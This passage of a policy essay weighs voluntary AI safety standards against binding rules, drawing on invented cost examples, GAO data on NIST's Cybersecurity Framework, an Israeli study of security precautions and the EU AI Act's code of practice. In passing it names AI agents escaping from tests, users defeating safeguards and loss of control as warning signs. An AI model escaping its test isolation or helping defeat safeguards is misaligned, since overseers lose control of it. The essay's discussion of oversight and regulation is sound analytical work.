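- after: 4 × 0.1 in 10,000 + 1 in 10,000 = 1.4 in 10,000

The total falls by 72%, so partial adoption is well worth having. But suppose the danger is a group looking for help with a pathogen. If the five models are equally capable, the group can use the one without safeguards, and the other four companies' precautions achieve very little. To prevent this, a voluntary standard needs every developer to adopt it, including the one least likely to join.

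### A company that can lose only what it is worth

Even a developer that knows exactly how dangerous its model is can have a financial reason to do too little about it. Suppose a developer called Alder is worth $1 trillion, its new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a $20 billion precaution would eliminate the risk. These figures are invented, although the International Monetary Fund estimated the economic cost of Covid-19 at more than $12 trillion.

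- expected harm to society: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion
- the most Alder can expect to lose: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- society's net gain from the precaution: $100 billion − $20 billion = $80 billion
- Alder's net loss from the precaution: $20 billion − $10 billion = $10 billion

Alder cannot pay out more than it is worth, so a board that considers only the shareholders' money will refuse the precaution, even if everyone agrees on the 1% and the courts would make the company pay every dollar it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. The problem is worse for smaller companies. A start-up worth $10 billion would expect to lose $100 million from the same model, a thousandth of the expected harm.

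The precaution is worthwhile for society if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, because its $20 billion cost is 0.2% of the $10 trillion loss. It is worthwhile for Alder alone only above 2%. Between those two figures, a rule makes Alder take a worthwhile precaution that it would otherwise refuse. Below 0.2%, the rule wastes money. At 0.1%, for example, Alder would have to spend $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion.

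Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about this range. Supporters of standards doubt that a regulator can tell 0.1% from 1%, and with present tests they are right. But Alder can't tell them apart either, and it has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Wrongly requiring the precaution would cost $10 billion, compared with $80 billion for wrongly not requiring it, so a regulator that thought the two probabilities equally likely should require it.

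Competition can make Alder skip even a precaution that pays for itself. Suppose a cheaper one costs $8 billion and also removes the whole risk. Alder would normally buy it, since it saves $10 billion in expected losses. But the work takes two months, during which Birch, which has an identical model and has taken no precaution, wins customers worth $5 billion to Alder. The total cost is now $13 billion, so Alder skips it, and Birch reasons the same way. If a law required both companies to take the precaution, neither would lose customers to the other and each would be $2 billion better off. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring something it does not do voluntarily.

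These calculations leave out the people who run companies. Executives would be exposed to a pandemic like everyone else, and some would accept a loss to avoid causing one. Many large investors also own shares in the airlines, shops and banks that a pandemic would damage, so they might want Alder to be more careful than its own share price alone would justify. But these restraints depend on who is in charge, and a policy on catastrophic risk also has to work for the least careful company.

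To change Alder's decision, the fine for skipping the $20 billion precaution would have to exceed $10 billion if Alder were certain to be caught, and $20 billion if inspectors caught only half of offenders. California's law caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of the precaution's price. An order to stop selling the model would have far more effect, because most of Alder's value depends on selling it.

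### The record of the Cybersecurity Framework

The nearest precedent for the AI framework is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. President Obama ordered it in February 2013, and NIST published it a year later for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks, power grids and water systems. Its 2018 revision had five functions (Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), 23 categories and 108 subcategories. Like the AI framework, it was voluntary and let users decide how much risk to accept.

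The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tracked the adoption of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), people had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times by October 2021, and many foreign governments had adopted it. But a download does not show that anyone used it. One or two federal agencies are responsible for helping each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. By November 2021, more than seven years after the framework was published, those agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, begun to do so in four, and not started in the other nine.

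The voluntary design was part of the reason, since no company had to adopt the framework or tell anyone whether it had. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food and agriculture sector and got too few answers to use. Treasury officials said they had no power to make banks reply. They also thought financial companies were unlikely to implement the framework unless regulators required it.

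GAO had recommended in 2020 that the agencies also collect evidence of improvement. The following figures come from the 2022 report and the recommendations page for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), which has entries updated as late as June 2026.

| Sector | What the government found | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 146 utilities went from 38% to 50% of the framework's activities | The utilities volunteered, and the country has roughly 50,000 community water systems |
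| Defence contractors | Practices improved by 42% on average | Covers only companies that assessed themselves more than once |
| Hospitals | Respondents had adopted 70.7% of the framework | One survey, with no comparison over time |
| Energy | 12 of 57 respondents reported better basic practices | Respondents' own opinions |
| Food and agriculture | "Unknown" | Companies were unwilling to share information |
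| Financial services | No sector-wide figure by February 2026 | Treasury cannot compel answers |

The water figures are the most informative because they follow the same utilities over time. The utilities' improvement of 12 percentage points is useful, but they also received free technical help and still lacked half of the recommended activities at the end. All the figures in the table measure what organisations did or thought. GAO also reported a result closer to actual security. Between April 2022 and June 2023, the average number of known, exploited vulnerabilities fell among organisations using a federal scanning service. Those organisations had chosen to let the government scan them, so the fall may be due more to the scans than to the framework.

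*Cybersecurity and the NIST Framework*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2024, found that across sectors, large organisations did well on the Protect and Detect functions, while smaller ones lacked the resources to implement the framework. The review described the framework's flexibility as a strength and its voluntary nature as a difficulty.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13800*, signed on May 11, 2017, ended federal agencies' choice over whether to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Each agency head had to use it "or any successor document", effective immediately. Within 90 days, each agency had to report which risks it had decided to accept and why. The Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office then had to judge whether those choices were "appropriate and sufficient" for the executive branch as a whole.

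This review addresses two problems that the AI framework leaves open. Reviewers outside the agency check its risk tolerance and add up the risks that all the agencies have accepted.

By May 2018, the two offices' review had rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk, partly because the agencies had not adopted elements of the framework. The government knew this because the order required agencies to report, but it had almost no comparable information about most private sectors.

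Agencies did not quickly fix the known weaknesses. Inspectors general judged that only 8 of 23 civilian agencies had effective security programmes in fiscal 2022, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity*. CIGIE, the council of inspectors general, covered a wider group of agencies in its *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024). Their security programmes matured on average, but the share that were effective stayed at about 60% throughout. In 2020, three years after the order, the SolarWinds hackers broke into at least nine federal agencies.

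This suggests that making a process compulsory improves records sooner than it improves security. It doesn't show that the order failed, because nobody knows how the agencies would have done without it. One important difference between agencies and companies is that the government cannot usefully fine itself or take an agency off the market.

### Evidence that precautions work

Few studies have tested whether security precautions reduce the number of attacks a company has to deal with. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, does so using a compulsory government survey of Israeli companies from 2020 and 2021. The survey did not concern NIST's framework, but it asked whether companies had followed a cybersecurity directive that the Israeli government published in 2017.

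In the raw data, companies with more precautions suffered more incidents, probably because many had bought protection after an attack or because they were attractive targets. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used companies' answers about the directive, since a company that had fully implemented it was likely to have put its precautions in place before the year in question. This left 993 companies that knew about the directive, of which 384 had implemented it in full.

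For the companies at greatest risk, the estimated chance of having to handle an incident in a year fell from 80% to 42% if they took six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and up-to-date software. The estimate is imprecise, with a published margin of error that runs from a fall of 81 percentage points to a rise of 5. The method also assumes that companies that followed the directive differed from the others only in their precautions, but they may also have had better staff. "Incident" included attacks that failed, and too few companies reported actual harm for the researchers to study it.

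The study is moderately good evidence that specific, checkable precautions help, but much weaker evidence for frameworks that describe outcomes and let the user choose the method. The researchers cite earlier work which found that companies often simply adopt a framework, although frameworks include no assessment of whether their precautions make a breach less likely.

### What carries over to rare disasters

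Some of this record applies directly to frontier AI. A voluntary document can spread widely and give people a common vocabulary, while the government may know little about who follows it. Large companies with security staff adopt more of it than small ones. Pressure from a regulator or customer also affects adoption, as the Treasury officials said.

Catastrophic AI risk offers far less experience to learn from than cybersecurity does. Of the 993 Israeli companies, 46% had to handle an incident within a year, so the researchers had hundreds of cases to compare. AI-assisted pandemics would be far too rare to study this way. The best substitute is to count warning signs, such as agents escaping from a test or users defeating safeguards. Developers would have to report these reliably, and the Cybersecurity Framework's record suggests they will not do so unless they must.

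A bank that neglects its security loses its own money and customers, whereas a developer whose model helps start a pandemic harms mostly strangers. Voluntary uptake of the burdensome parts of the AI framework will therefore probably be lower than it was for the cybersecurity framework, even if uptake of the easier parts is just as high.

Governments can also wait for a serious cyberattack before they make a rule. The US government did this with pipelines, and the resulting fuel shortages ended within days. Waiting for a first AI-assisted pandemic would allow far more harm.

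### The European mixture

The European Union has tried to combine the two approaches in its AI Act. The Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to anyone who sells the model in the EU, so a developer can avoid them only by staying out of a market of about 450 million people.

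The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from more than 1,000 participants and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both companies still have all the legal duties, which is the main difference from the White House pledges.

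Under the safety chapter, a developer has to consider four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST had left loss of control out of its generative AI profile. The developer defines levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decides which it will accept. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. It normally uses independent outside evaluators, and it sends a report to the Commission's AI Office before release.

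The developer still writes its own risk tolerance, as Alder does under NIST's Map 1.5, but an official can reject it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to recall a model is a stronger threat than the fine, which is limited to €3 billion for a company with revenue of €100 billion. That limit is at least 2,500 times California's maximum for a violation, but less than the $10 billion that would change Alder's mind in the example.

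A law that depends on another text can take effect before companies know how to comply with it. The experts finished the code ten weeks after its legal deadline of May 2 and about three weeks before the duties began, so companies had little time to prepare. The private European bodies that were to write technical standards for the Act's high-risk systems also missed their original deadline in April 2025.

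The AI Office also needs the knowledge to challenge a developer. If Alder sends it a report that accepts 50 expected deaths a year, someone in the office has to understand the biology well enough to say that this is too many and to defend the decision in court. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to say whether it will use them this way.

### When each approach does better

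Voluntary standards work best when a company can pay for the harm it might cause, victims can identify the company, and incidents are common enough to learn from. A hospital's complaint about wrong drug doses meets all three conditions. Voluntary standards also suit work that changes quickly, such as the best way to run a red-team exercise, because a legal requirement would soon be out of date.

Binding rules work better than voluntary standards when the harm could exceed what the company is worth, or when one careless developer can undo the others' precautions. AI-assisted pandemics meet both conditions. But the case for a binding rule also depends on whether officials can check compliance, which is easier for some duties than for others.

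| Duty | Can an official check it now? | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Binding rule |
| Isolate agents during tests | Mostly, with technical inspection | Binding rule, with methods in a standard |
| Protect model weights from theft | Mostly, with technical inspection | Binding rule, with methods in a standard |
| Let outsiders test a model before release | Yes | Binding rule |
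| Use particular tests for dangerous biology | Yes, but the tests soon go out of date | Standard |
| Keep the added risk below a fixed limit | Only in extreme cases | Binding duty to state and defend a limit, which an official can reject |

The first four duties don't require anyone to know whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%, so they can take effect before better tests exist.

A mixture like the European one does better than a voluntary standard alone if its binding duty applies to developers that reject the standard, an official can overrule a developer's risk tolerance, and the duty still holds if the standard is late. To meet the last condition, a law might require outside testing from a certain date and let developers choose a reasonable method until the official one is ready.

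The mixture also needs a capable regulator, because every important decision in it requires judgement. An office with too few experts would tend to accept whatever developers sent it. A few simple rules of the kind Accountable Tech and its partners wanted would then probably protect people better, even if they were cruder. A small office can check whether a developer had an outside group run a biology test before release, but it may not be able to challenge the developer's interpretation of the result.
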